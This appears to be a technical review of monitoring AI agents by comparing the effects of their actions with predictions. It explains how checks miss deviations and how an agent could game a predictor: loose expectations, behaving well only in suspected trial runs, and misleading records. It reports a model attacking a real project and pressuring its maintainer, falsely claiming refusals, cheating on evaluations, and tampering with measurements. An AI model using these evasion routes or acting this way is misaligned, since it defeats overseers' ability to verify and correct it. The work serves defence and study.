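A permitted change made for a bad purpose is harder to catch because nothing is wrong with the change itself. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related case with EffectMatch, a system that compares an action's changes with the approved ones, where possible before making them permanent. They replaced the trusted source of an approval with an untrusted one and kept the effects the same. Comparing all the effects was not enough to reject the action in any of the 20 trials. EffectMatch rejected it in all 20 because it also checks who gave the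 approval. This kind of check can't be applied to an agent's intention, which has no such source for a program to check.

### The AppWorld and WorkArena audit

Checks in everyday use are often less complete than a full state diff. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the verifiers of two benchmarks. Verifiers are programs that decide whether an agent completed its task. AppWorld's tasks involve operating simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena's are browser tasks on ServiceNow.

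Abrich used mutation testing, a method in which somebody plants errors to find out whether a test detects them:

1. Start with the benchmark's own correct solution and change one thing in it by hand.
2. Run the edited solution from a fresh starting state.
3. Inspect the resulting state without using the verifier.
4. Run the verifier and record whether it passes the result.

A pass counted as a false positive only if the separate inspection confirmed that the result was wrong. This matters because some edits are harmless. For example, liking the same song twice may leave only one like.

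| Planted error | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 of 168 runs rejected | 84 of 93 rejected, and the other 9 were harmless |
| Unrequested change | 6 duplicate writes passed, 9 runs rejected, 33 passes with no extra write recorded | 36 of 36 runs passed |
| Correct run of a slightly different task | 43 of 43 rejected | 75 of 75 rejected |

The verifiers caught subtle errors in the requested work as well as crude ones. The 168 AppWorld runs covered 48 tasks. In 48 runs, the edited solution reported success without writing anything, and in another 48 it left out the last write. In 39, it kept only the first of several similar writes, and in 33 it changed a single written value. The tests rejected all 168. Each slightly different task in the last row of the table changed a single parameter of the right one, such as the amount or recipient of a payment.

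Both verifiers were much worse at catching extra changes, which break the frame condition. One AppWorld task asks an agent to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. The edited one repeated the last request, so a coworker received two, and it still passed. The tests put the new requests into a lookup table organised by receiver and amount, where two identical requests share one entry. In the other affected task, the agent adds songs to a queue, and the tests compare the songs as sets. A set contains each item only once:

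{A, B, C, C} = {A, B, C}

The same problem can affect any comparison of expected and observed effects. Two duplicate rows have different identifiers, so a raw state diff lists both. If the check ignores identifiers because they can't be predicted, and treats what remains as a set, the two rows count as one. EffectMatch avoids this by using multisets, which record how often each item occurs.

Abrich closed the AppWorld gap by adding one count assertion to the tests for each type of task. The tests now required exactly one new request per coworker who still owed money, and required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. They rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs, as well as all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. In one of those 13 runs, the agent had also started playing music without being asked. Both versions of the tests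 passed that run, so the repair closed only the gap that Abrich had found.

WorkArena checks whether an agent filling in a form changes fields outside the task, but it usually loses the result. A script in the web page sets a flag when it detects such a change, and submitting the form loads a new page, which normally erases the flag. Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, each with one correct run and one that also filled in an unrequested field. Only 36 pairs were valid. Most of the others were invalid because one form assigned new serial numbers that interfered with the experiment's own checks, or because a field was hidden or locked. The verifier passed both runs in all 36 valid pairs.

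A second experiment ran the verifier after every field instead of only at the end. It caught all 12 unrequested fields when the agent filled them in first. When the agent filled them in last, it caught the four drop-down fields but missed the eight others. According to Abrich, a drop-down registers a change as soon as somebody chooses an option, but a text field registers it only when the cursor leaves. If the next click is on "submit", the flag appears just before the page holding it disappears. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

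These numbers are not error rates, because Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code. The contrast between the two kinds of error also partly reflects where Abrich looked, as the paper acknowledges. Variants of the same task nearly always received the same verdict, so the six duplicates amount to two independent findings. The only unrequested change tested in AppWorld was a repeated final write. Abrich also runs a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions. Still, the lookup table and the erased flag are specific faults with clear explanations, and fixing them changed the verdicts.

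### Deviations that agents produce themselves

Agents also send duplicate payment requests without anyone planting the error. Abrich found that in 29 of the 249 published AppWorld baseline runs that created a payment request, the agent sent the same request twice. All 29 runs failed, some because a test counted the requests and some for other reasons. But at least three published training methods use tasks that include the dinner payments and compute rewards only from the tests. These methods would give a run with a duplicate there the same reward as a correct run, so training would not discourage the error.

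Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks designed to provoke damage, for a total of 2,128 runs, and compared the whole database before and after each run. In one task, a planned change needed a board's approval, and the agent was supposed to stop and wait for it. In the main test, three models altered records without approval in 20 runs. In 18 of these, the agent left the change's status alone and edited something else, such as its description, the implementation plan or a note on a related incident. The comparison of the whole database caught all 18, but the benchmark's own checks passed them because they tested only the status and whether the incident had been reopened.

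Some of these edits sound minor, and it is debatable whether they all count as damage. The same task also produced more serious cases. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused, so anyone judging those runs by the agent's words would have counted them as safe. The other models rarely did this.

Testing an agent before deployment is a poor substitute for comparing states after every run, because tests can miss damage that happens only sometimes. In Khurdi's experiments, no combination of model and task caused damage every time. Among 13 combinations that sometimes did, a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, so a tester would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any.

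### What a complete comparison catches

EffectMatch comes closer to comparing full state diffs. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks. They worked out each task's approved changes in advance from the request, the initial state and the business rules. They then planted four kinds of fault: a missing write, a duplicate write, a wrong value and a change to an extra field. In nine of the 48 combinations of task and fault, the duplicate write had no effect, so the result was still the approved one. EffectMatch rejected the other 39 in each of three repetitions and accepted every correct run.

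Another test used three database tasks in which hidden triggers added a record, removed a row or altered a value. EffectMatch stopped all of these faults, but a rule that examined only the commands missed them because the commands were the same as in a correct run.

Checking results also helped in 38 pairs of cases that were identical until the action ran, when one case in each pair produced a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, deciding beforehand, approved both cases in eight pairs and withheld approval from both in the other 30, so it let through eight hidden effects and held up 30 harmless actions. A comparison after execution sorted all 76 cases correctly.

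These are favourable conditions, since each task had a complete list of approved changes and the observer could see every relevant table. Whether EffectMatch catches a deviation also depends on whether it compares exact values or only the kind of operation, the table and the number of writes. If the approved change is to mark an invoice as paid and the agent marks it as cancelled, the coarser comparison accepts the result because both changes are single updates to the invoice table.

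In ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated phone tasks, the official checks focus on goals and can miss extra changes that a complete comparison catches. Abrich cites a study by Sun (2026) that altered correct final states in three benchmarks and reran the official checks. The checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all extra changes in ToolSandbox. Zhang and colleagues independently planted an extra reminder in 12 ToolSandbox runs. The official checks accepted all 12 runs, while EffectMatch rejected them all.

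An effect contract can also miss most deviations if its coverage is poor. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang planted faults in tools and used trial calls to test whether the tools still met their contracts. In a small artificial domain, 229 of the faults changed a tool's behaviour, and the checker missed 225 of them. For 119, the contract had no clause about the affected behaviour. For another 86, it had a suitable clause, but none of the trial calls put the tool in a state where the fault appeared. The checker crashed on the remaining 20.

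This test checked tools in advance, so the result does not carry over directly to checking an agent's actions. A comparison after a live action examines the state the action produced, so it does not depend on choosing the right trial call, but it still needs a suitable clause. EvoUndo avoids this problem by treating any recorded change outside the contract as a violation.

### Small mismatches that add up

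A setting such as a firewall rule either matches the prediction or does not, so checking it requires no alarm threshold. Other quantities, such as the daily cost of a cloud account, always differ a little from the prediction. Raising an alarm at every difference would make the check useless, but a fixed tolerance would allow any number of differences just below the limit.

Control engineers deal with this by adding up mismatches over time. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes the usual test, called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. With an allowance of 1 per step, the rule is:

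S = max(0, S + r − 1)

Here r is the size of the mismatch in the current step, and S is a running total that starts at zero and cannot become negative. Suppose the check raises an alarm when S exceeds 5:

| Mismatch in every step | What happens to S | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | step 3 |
| 2 | grows by 1 per step | step 6 |
| 1.5 | grows by 0.5 per step | step 11 |
| 1.1 | grows by 0.1 per step | step 51 |
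| 1 | stays at 0 | never |

A check that judged each mismatch on its own and raised an alarm only above 2.5 would miss every row but the first. The cumulative test catches any mismatch that stays above the allowance, though it may take a long time. A steady mismatch of 1 never triggers it. If r is the number of dollars by which the daily bill exceeds the prediction, an agent could leave a $1-a-day server running and waste $365 a year without triggering an alarm.

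*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out that reducing the allowance too far makes the total grow even without a fault or attack, while setting it too high can hide one. For a common way of scoring normally distributed errors, an allowance larger than the number of measurements prevents this growth. With ten measurements, harmless noise adds an average of 10 to the total per step, so the allowance has to be above 10.

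In the server example, a state diff would detect the server more directly, because it would appear as an extra record on the day the agent creates it. Cumulative tests are more useful where no exact record exists or the expected value is only an estimate.

Edits to text documents are hard to check because the agent is supposed to change the text, and nobody knows the exact new wording in advance. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of editing tasks, using documents from 52 professional domains. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end. An effect contract that listed only the file to be changed would have passed every edit.

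The errors in these documents were rare but severe, so limiting each task to a particular part of the document and requiring the rest to stay identical would probably help more than a more sensitive cumulative test. Comparing only with the previous version is risky, because any damage the check misses becomes part of the next baseline.

### Deviations that no threshold catches

Some deviations would be invisible even if the check raised an alarm at the slightest mismatch. Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied this problem in power grids, where operators work out the state of the grid from many meter readings. A simplified model of the readings is:

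z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, H describes how the readings depend on the state, and e is measurement noise. A program finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then computes the *residual*, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from x̂. A broken meter usually gives a reading that is inconsistent with the others, which makes the residual large.

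Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change to the state that the attacker wants to fake. As *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) sets out, the estimate moves by exactly c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings are exactly those that a different but possible state would produce, so the residual does not change and lowering the alarm threshold does not help. *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) concludes that every method based only on the residual should fail to detect such readings, and that detection requires additional information about the system.

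On RDS, the speed of the older gp2 disks rises in proportion to their size. A 200 GiB disk has a baseline speed of 600 operations per second, and a 500 GiB disk has 1,500. Suppose a disk should be 200 GiB, but an agent enlarges it to 500. A check that tests only whether the size and speed match each other finds no error, because both have changed together. The same check would detect a change to the speed alone.

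A comparison with a recorded expectation catches the 500 GiB disk because somebody set the expected size at 200 GiB before the action. The power grid result, in which wrong values go undetected, applies only when the check infers the correct state from the same records that the deviation altered. A predictor would have this weakness if it inferred the intended disk size from the settings after the resize, or if it started from a record that the agent had already falsified. An agent could also exploit this weakness on purpose.

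### Experiments with graded deviations

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have introduced increasingly subtle deviations into the software state an agent changes and measured detection at each level. Abrich and Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of fault, but did not vary how subtle each kind was. The closest graded experiments are on simulated robots and industrial plants.

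Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, trained a world model for each of four simulated robots to predict the next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong gradually distorted the readings for the remaining 700, testing 16 strengths of distortion. Three types of detector were used to flag unusually large prediction errors. When the distortion grew steadily, the detection rate rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% as the strength increased. The strength at which it rose depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For one type of detector, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004.

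Larger world models made smaller errors but did not detect weaker distortions. Hong attributes this to the detector measuring errors relative to their normal variation, which shrinks as the model improves. Timing could also matter more than accuracy. At one intermediate distortion strength, a one-legged robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any detector raised an alarm.

No detector caught distortion that rose and fell periodically. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling each other. But the growing distortion reached 700 times its nominal strength by the end, while the periodic one never exceeded its nominal strength. The experiment therefore does not establish that detectors would also miss periodic distortion as large as the growing one.

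Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on data from a real test facility cooled by liquid sodium and a simulated chemical plant. Blakely added up to nine kinds of disturbance to recordings of normal operation, each at four levels of severity. The detectors had a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged at the second level, where values often lie far from normal operation but stay within permitted limits:

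| Disturbance | Real facility: statistical | Real facility: neural | Simulator: statistical | Simulator: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Earlier readings replayed as current ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One detector measured only how quickly readings changed, so the severity of some disturbances made no difference to it. When Blakely shifted a reading by a constant amount, the differences between successive readings stayed the same, and on the real facility the detector did no better than chance at any of the four severities. It did even worse when a sensor was stuck at one value, because a stuck sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. Another detector, which compared the levels of the readings,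 separated the stuck sensors from normal data perfectly.

The replayed readings had been normal when the facility first recorded them, so a detector had little to find. An agent's supervisor would face the same difficulty if a cloud service returned an old copy of the settings after the action. The second record would be identical to the first, so the diff would be empty and would not show the open firewall. If the task required a change, as a resize does, the empty diff would at least reveal that something was wrong.

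Detection rates measured on noisy sensors do not carry over to cloud settings, which normally stay exactly the same until somebody changes them. A graded test for agents would do better to vary how closely a deviation resembles the expected effect. Suppose a task requires the agent to allow one office address through the firewall. The planted errors could allow the whole internet, an unrelated address, or an address that differs from the office's by one digit. An exact comparison should catch all three, but a contract that lists only "firewall rule" would pass them all. A person or language model reviewing the diff might notice that the whole internet was allowed but overlook the one-digit difference.

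## How could an agent game the predictor?

Abrich and Zhang and colleagues planted their errors by hand, so the errors did not adapt to the check as an agent might. An agent *games* the predictor if its action has effects that nobody sanctioned, but the comparison passes because of how the agent wrote the expectation, behaved in a trial run or affected the records. The agent need not plan to deceive, since training can favour such behaviour without anyone intending it. Researchers have observed parts of the problem in current models, while other parts rest on arguments about what an agent could do or what training would reward.

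### Expectations that are too loose

If an agent writes its own expectation, it can list every setting of the database and its network, and almost anything it does will then pass the containment test. An agent that is unsure what a resize affects also has a reason to list too much, so an overly broad list doesn't by itself show bad intent.

One remedy is to charge for width. Suppose each place on the list costs 1 point and each change outside the list costs 10. On an older gp2 disk, a harmless resize changes the storage, the speed limit and the status:

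| List | Places listed | Changes outside the list | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage only | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Storage, speed limit, status | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Every database and network setting | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Write λ for the cost of listing a place, μ for the cost of an unlisted change, and p for the probability that the place will change. Listing the place is cheaper when:

p × μ > λ, or p > λ/μ

With these penalties, the best strategy is to list every place with more than a 10% chance of changing. If the operator raises μ to 100, the threshold falls to 1% and the lists get longer.

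An agent about to open the firewall can predict that the rule will change, and it loses 1 point if it declares the change and 10 if it hides it. The scoring therefore favours declaring the change, which lets a reviewer compare it with what the person allowed. But the scoring doesn't deter the agent from making the change. Raising the penalty for listing the firewall wouldn't help much either, because above 10 points the agent would lose less by leaving it off. Requiring approval for sensitive settings is simpler.

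The penalty for broad predictions also has to account for the range of values a prediction allows. "Storage: 200 GB or more" names only one place where a change can occur, but it would allow a 500 GB disk.

The other remedy is to have a separate author write the list from the request, without seeing the agent's plan. The operator can keep both lists and ask about any place that appears only on the agent's. Many of these additions will be legitimate, because the separate author will miss side effects that the agent knows about.

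Even a precise expectation may be a poor guide if the agent writes it in reply to a question and then returns to the task. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides some evidence for this. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge on a simulated network and left internet access on. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

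In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. They summarised the model's work up to just before it submitted the code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the tools' replies, or asked it directly about the target.

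With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task, but even with 16 it went on with the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it went on in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. For three of the six, this gap between answers and actions was clear with one wording of the question but not with another.

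These questions were about harm and scope, not which settings would change, so they are only indirect evidence about written expectations. But an operator who asks an agent what it is about to change relies on the same kind of answer. It is safer to derive the expectation from the command the agent issues.

### Different conduct in a trial run

A trial run on a copy is informative only if the agent would do the same on the live system. Suppose an agent recognises the copy and only resizes the disk there. The operator sees nothing unexpected and approves the live run, in which the agent resizes the disk and also opens the firewall. The comparison afterwards still shows the firewall change as an unexpected effect, but by then the firewall is open.

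Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the most striking figure, for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Järviniemi and colleagues measured suspicion in eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses, in which investigators examine the model's internal signals and a judge scores whether a suspicion is connected to a concrete choice.

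| What the testers counted | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | Mythos 5.2, pre-release | 96% |
| The same, during the security challenges | Mythos 5 | 2% |
| Identified the challenge as such a test when asked afterwards | Mythos 5 | 45% |
| Stated that its tools' replies were fabricated | GPT-6 Astra | 89% |
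| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% |
| The same | each of the other six models | under 10% |
| Internal signals connected a suspicion to a choice | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| The same | Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 | 36%, 35%, 32% |

The figures come from different tests and measures, so the 96% and the 43% do not contradict each other.

An agent can suspect that it is being tested without gaming the test. In the simulated challenges, the suspicion was correct, and a careful agent might well mention it. Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which cheema quotes, the model may point out a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. For a trial run, it matters whether the agent's behaviour changes, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little information about the direction or size of any such change in Mythos 5.2.

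*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Only the line changed, so it probably caused Fable 5.2 to cheat less, but the experiment used one environment and peralice calls the work tentative.

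In the security challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

An agent can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation is simulated. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and carried on. An agent that mistakes the live database for a copy might open the firewall because it assumes nobody can be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model describes the test as simulated in its reasoning.

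Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent would open the firewall in every live run but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a trial. If it suspects 96% of trials, only 4% would reveal the problem. No experiment here shows an agent behaving like this, and the 96% comes from one model in one set of tests. But a clean trial is weaker evidence if the tester doesn't know how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a trial.

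The first remedy is for the operator to make the copy more like the live system, with the same permissions, similar amounts of data and realistic activity by other users. Many of the differences that cause innocent mismatches could also help an agent recognise the copy, so removing them reduces both problems. The copy can't match the live system completely, because a safe copy has no access to real outside services.

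The second remedy is to check the live run too. If the firewall opens in the live run but not in the trial, the operator can replay the live commands on a fresh copy of the system. If the firewall opens again, the agent's commands caused the change, and the agent behaved differently in the trial. If it stays closed, the cause may be a difference between the two systems or another user's change. Different behaviour in the trial doesn't prove that the agent recognised it as a trial, because language models vary from run to run. A difference that recurs over many tasks would be stronger evidence.

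### A predictor that depends on the agent

A predictor can also go wrong by relying on what the agent writes. Suppose an agent describes the live database as a test system and argues that an open firewall would therefore expose nobody. If the predictor uses this argument, it may predict that the change is harmless. This can happen even when the agent is mistaken rather than lying.

The replays contain many examples of such reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer of the project it attacked was an AI agent because the project contained a file with instructions for AI coding assistants. But people who use coding assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the models' answers. Every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.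 They interpret this as a kind of motivated reasoning, probably directed at completing the task, but they had little information about the model's training.

They also cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident of its own. A monitoring model reviewing the runs afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the agent's reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

People can also be misled by what an agent writes about its own code. peralice skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and suspected the grader was faulty, based on what Fable 5.2 had written. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's description were slightly different from those its code used.

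The remedy is to give the predictor only the action and the recorded state:

Ê = f(state, action), and not f(state, action, agent's explanation)

An agent could mislead the predictor through text in its actions and in records, such as comments in a script or a name it chose for a database. A program can remove the comments before the predictor reads the script, and it can look up the database's type and address instead of relying on its name.

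Ignoring the agent's reasoning would waste useful evidence, since an agent may openly mention that it is about to open a firewall. As a compromise, the predictor could use the agent's explanation to add effects to its list but never to remove any. If the agent writes that the resize needs an open firewall, the predictor adds the firewall and somebody reviews it, but a claim that the firewall is harmless doesn't change the list.

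A predictor can also share the agent's errors without reading its text. Suppose the agent and the predictor each have a 10% chance of wrongly believing that a resize requires an open firewall. Write p for that chance and ρ for the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 1% |
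| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% |

When the agent and the predictor are both wrong, the agent opens the firewall and the predictor has already listed that change, so there is no mismatch. If the predictor is a second copy of the agent's own model, the two could make many of the same mistakes.

Using a different model should lower the correlation, but it doesn't guarantee independence. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models, including two from OpenAI, whether the maintainer was real, all of them gave some invalid justifications, and Mythos 5 gave the most. They all worked from a summary of Mythos 5's run, which may have led them towards the same conclusions. A different model therefore helps more if it also gets its information from a separate source, such as settings that a program reads directly from the cloud service.

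### Records that differ from the world

The discussion so far has assumed that the second record is accurate. If it contains an error that matches the prediction, the comparison can pass even though the world is in a different state. This goes further than a deviation that leaves no trace in the record, because the record contains false evidence that the action had the predicted effect.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system controls a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor receives a camera's pictures so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences, people judge the predicted pictures, and the system carries out a sequence whose pictures look good.

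Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. The predictor would correctly forecast a picture of a diamond, so comparing the forecast with the picture would find no mismatch, even though the diamond was gone.

Christiano and colleagues think several independent sensors are worth having, but they don't want to rely on them. Adding more may not work against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect against the system that is supposed to guard the diamond.

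They propose asking the predictor instead. To forecast the false picture correctly, it must in some sense contain the information that somebody interfered with the camera. A second part of the model, the *reporter*, would use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Researchers could train the reporter on simple cases in which people know the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training:

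- The *direct translator* turns the predictor's own information into an answer. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in the building, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. When the picture is misleading, only the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. Training on simple cases doesn't show researchers which one they have. If people sometimes label those cases wrongly, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

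Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal based on pairs of worlds that look identical on camera. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But answers can also vary for irrelevant reasons, and a reward for variation alone would reward those answers too.

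The argument so far concerns a hypothetical system. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned part of it into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. *Measurement tampering* means making several measurements show a good result that has not occurred. They built four datasets, each with a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong. A detector has to tell real successes from fake ones without access to the true answers for the untrusted part.

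One dataset represents a small vault as a list of objects that begins with a diamond. Short programs add, remove or replace objects, and three measurements check the highest shine of any object in the list, the highest hardness, and the list's printed description. In the fake successes, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there when it has been removed or replaced.

Another dataset contains small programs with tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so all the measurements look good even though the function is wrong.

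Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to detect tampering from the models' internal signals. One method learns from cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something has interfered with at least one of them. Some methods beat simple baselines on three datasets, but the baselines did better on the small programs. No method reached the best achievable performance.

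The researchers created the fake successes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to tamper. The models were also small by current standards.

Later work on *mechanistic anomaly detection* looks more broadly for signs that a model has produced an output by an unusual internal process, without requiring anyone to understand the process fully. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They found that some worked well on particular tasks but none worked across all models and tasks, and concluded that high-stakes use needs better methods. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) warns that adversaries can disguise internal signals. It instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much training examples contributed to an output.

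Other researchers have tried to extract hidden knowledge directly. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word with methods that used only the model's outputs and with methods that examined its internal signals. Finding one word that the researchers already knew is much easier than finding out whether a model knows that a record is false.

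Models already produce results that only look right. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and notes that a model can appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting the task or its environment. This is a weaker case than the vault scenario, in which a predictor forecasts the false reading and the people relying on it have no other evidence.

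For cloud settings, independent measurement is a practical remedy. After the storage task, the operator can read the firewall settings and also try to connect to the database from an outside machine. If the connection succeeds, the database is reachable, whatever the settings page shows. A failed connection is less conclusive, because something other than the firewall may have blocked it. The agent should have no access to the test machine or the results. Two screens that read the same stored setting count as one measurement, because a wrong value would appear on both.

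### Training against the check

A developer might want to reward an agent for matching its predictions:

reward = task reward − α × number of mismatches

Here α sets the penalty for each mismatch. The agent can raise this reward by making fewer unauthorised changes, but also by making vaguer predictions. If a broad list of predicted changes counts as a match, training will favour broad lists.

A stricter scoring rule removes the advantage of vagueness. The predictor gives each possible outcome a probability, and the penalty depends on the probability P that it gave to the actual outcome:

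penalty = −log₂ P

On average, a forecaster gets the lowest penalty under this rule by stating its true probabilities, provided that it can't influence the outcome. An agent can influence the outcome, because it chooses the action. Suppose a resize on an unfamiliar system has four equally likely sets of side effects:

| Action | Possible outcomes | Penalty with honest probabilities |
|---|---|---|
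| Resize the disk | four, equally likely | 2 bits |
| Open the firewall rule | one, certain | 0 bits |
| Do nothing | one, certain | 0 bits |

Even with honest predictions, the penalty favours doing nothing or opening the firewall over the resize the person asked for, because it measures how predictable an action is, not whether anyone approved it. If α is high, an agent could learn to avoid complicated systems or leave tasks unfinished.

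If a developer keeps retraining the predictor on the agent's recorded actions, the predictor may learn to predict the agent's bad habits. An agent that regularly opened a firewall during resizes would cause mismatches at first, but they would stop once the predictor had learned to predict that change.

These are arguments about incentives, but a related effect did occur in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, where a world model learned to add praise to its predictions because the judge scored them higher when it did. The predictor was gaming a judge rather than being gamed by an agent, but the case shows that training can exploit a weakness in the scoring. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training which favours task completion contributed to Mythos 5's conduct, though they call their evidence indirect.

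The simplest remedy is to keep the comparison out of the agent's reward and use it only for supervision. If a developer trains on it, the reward should also depend on completing the task, and the penalty should apply to unsanctioned effects, not to mismatches. The developer also should not update the predictor on the agent's runs unless somebody has reviewed them.

Keeping some measurements out of training also helps. If unexpected effects fall from 10% to 1% of runs on the settings that affect the reward, but stay at 10% on comparable settings that do not, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the check without becoming more careful in general. Choosing between models by their mismatch rates creates a weaker pressure to game the check, so the developer should keep some measurements out of that choice too.
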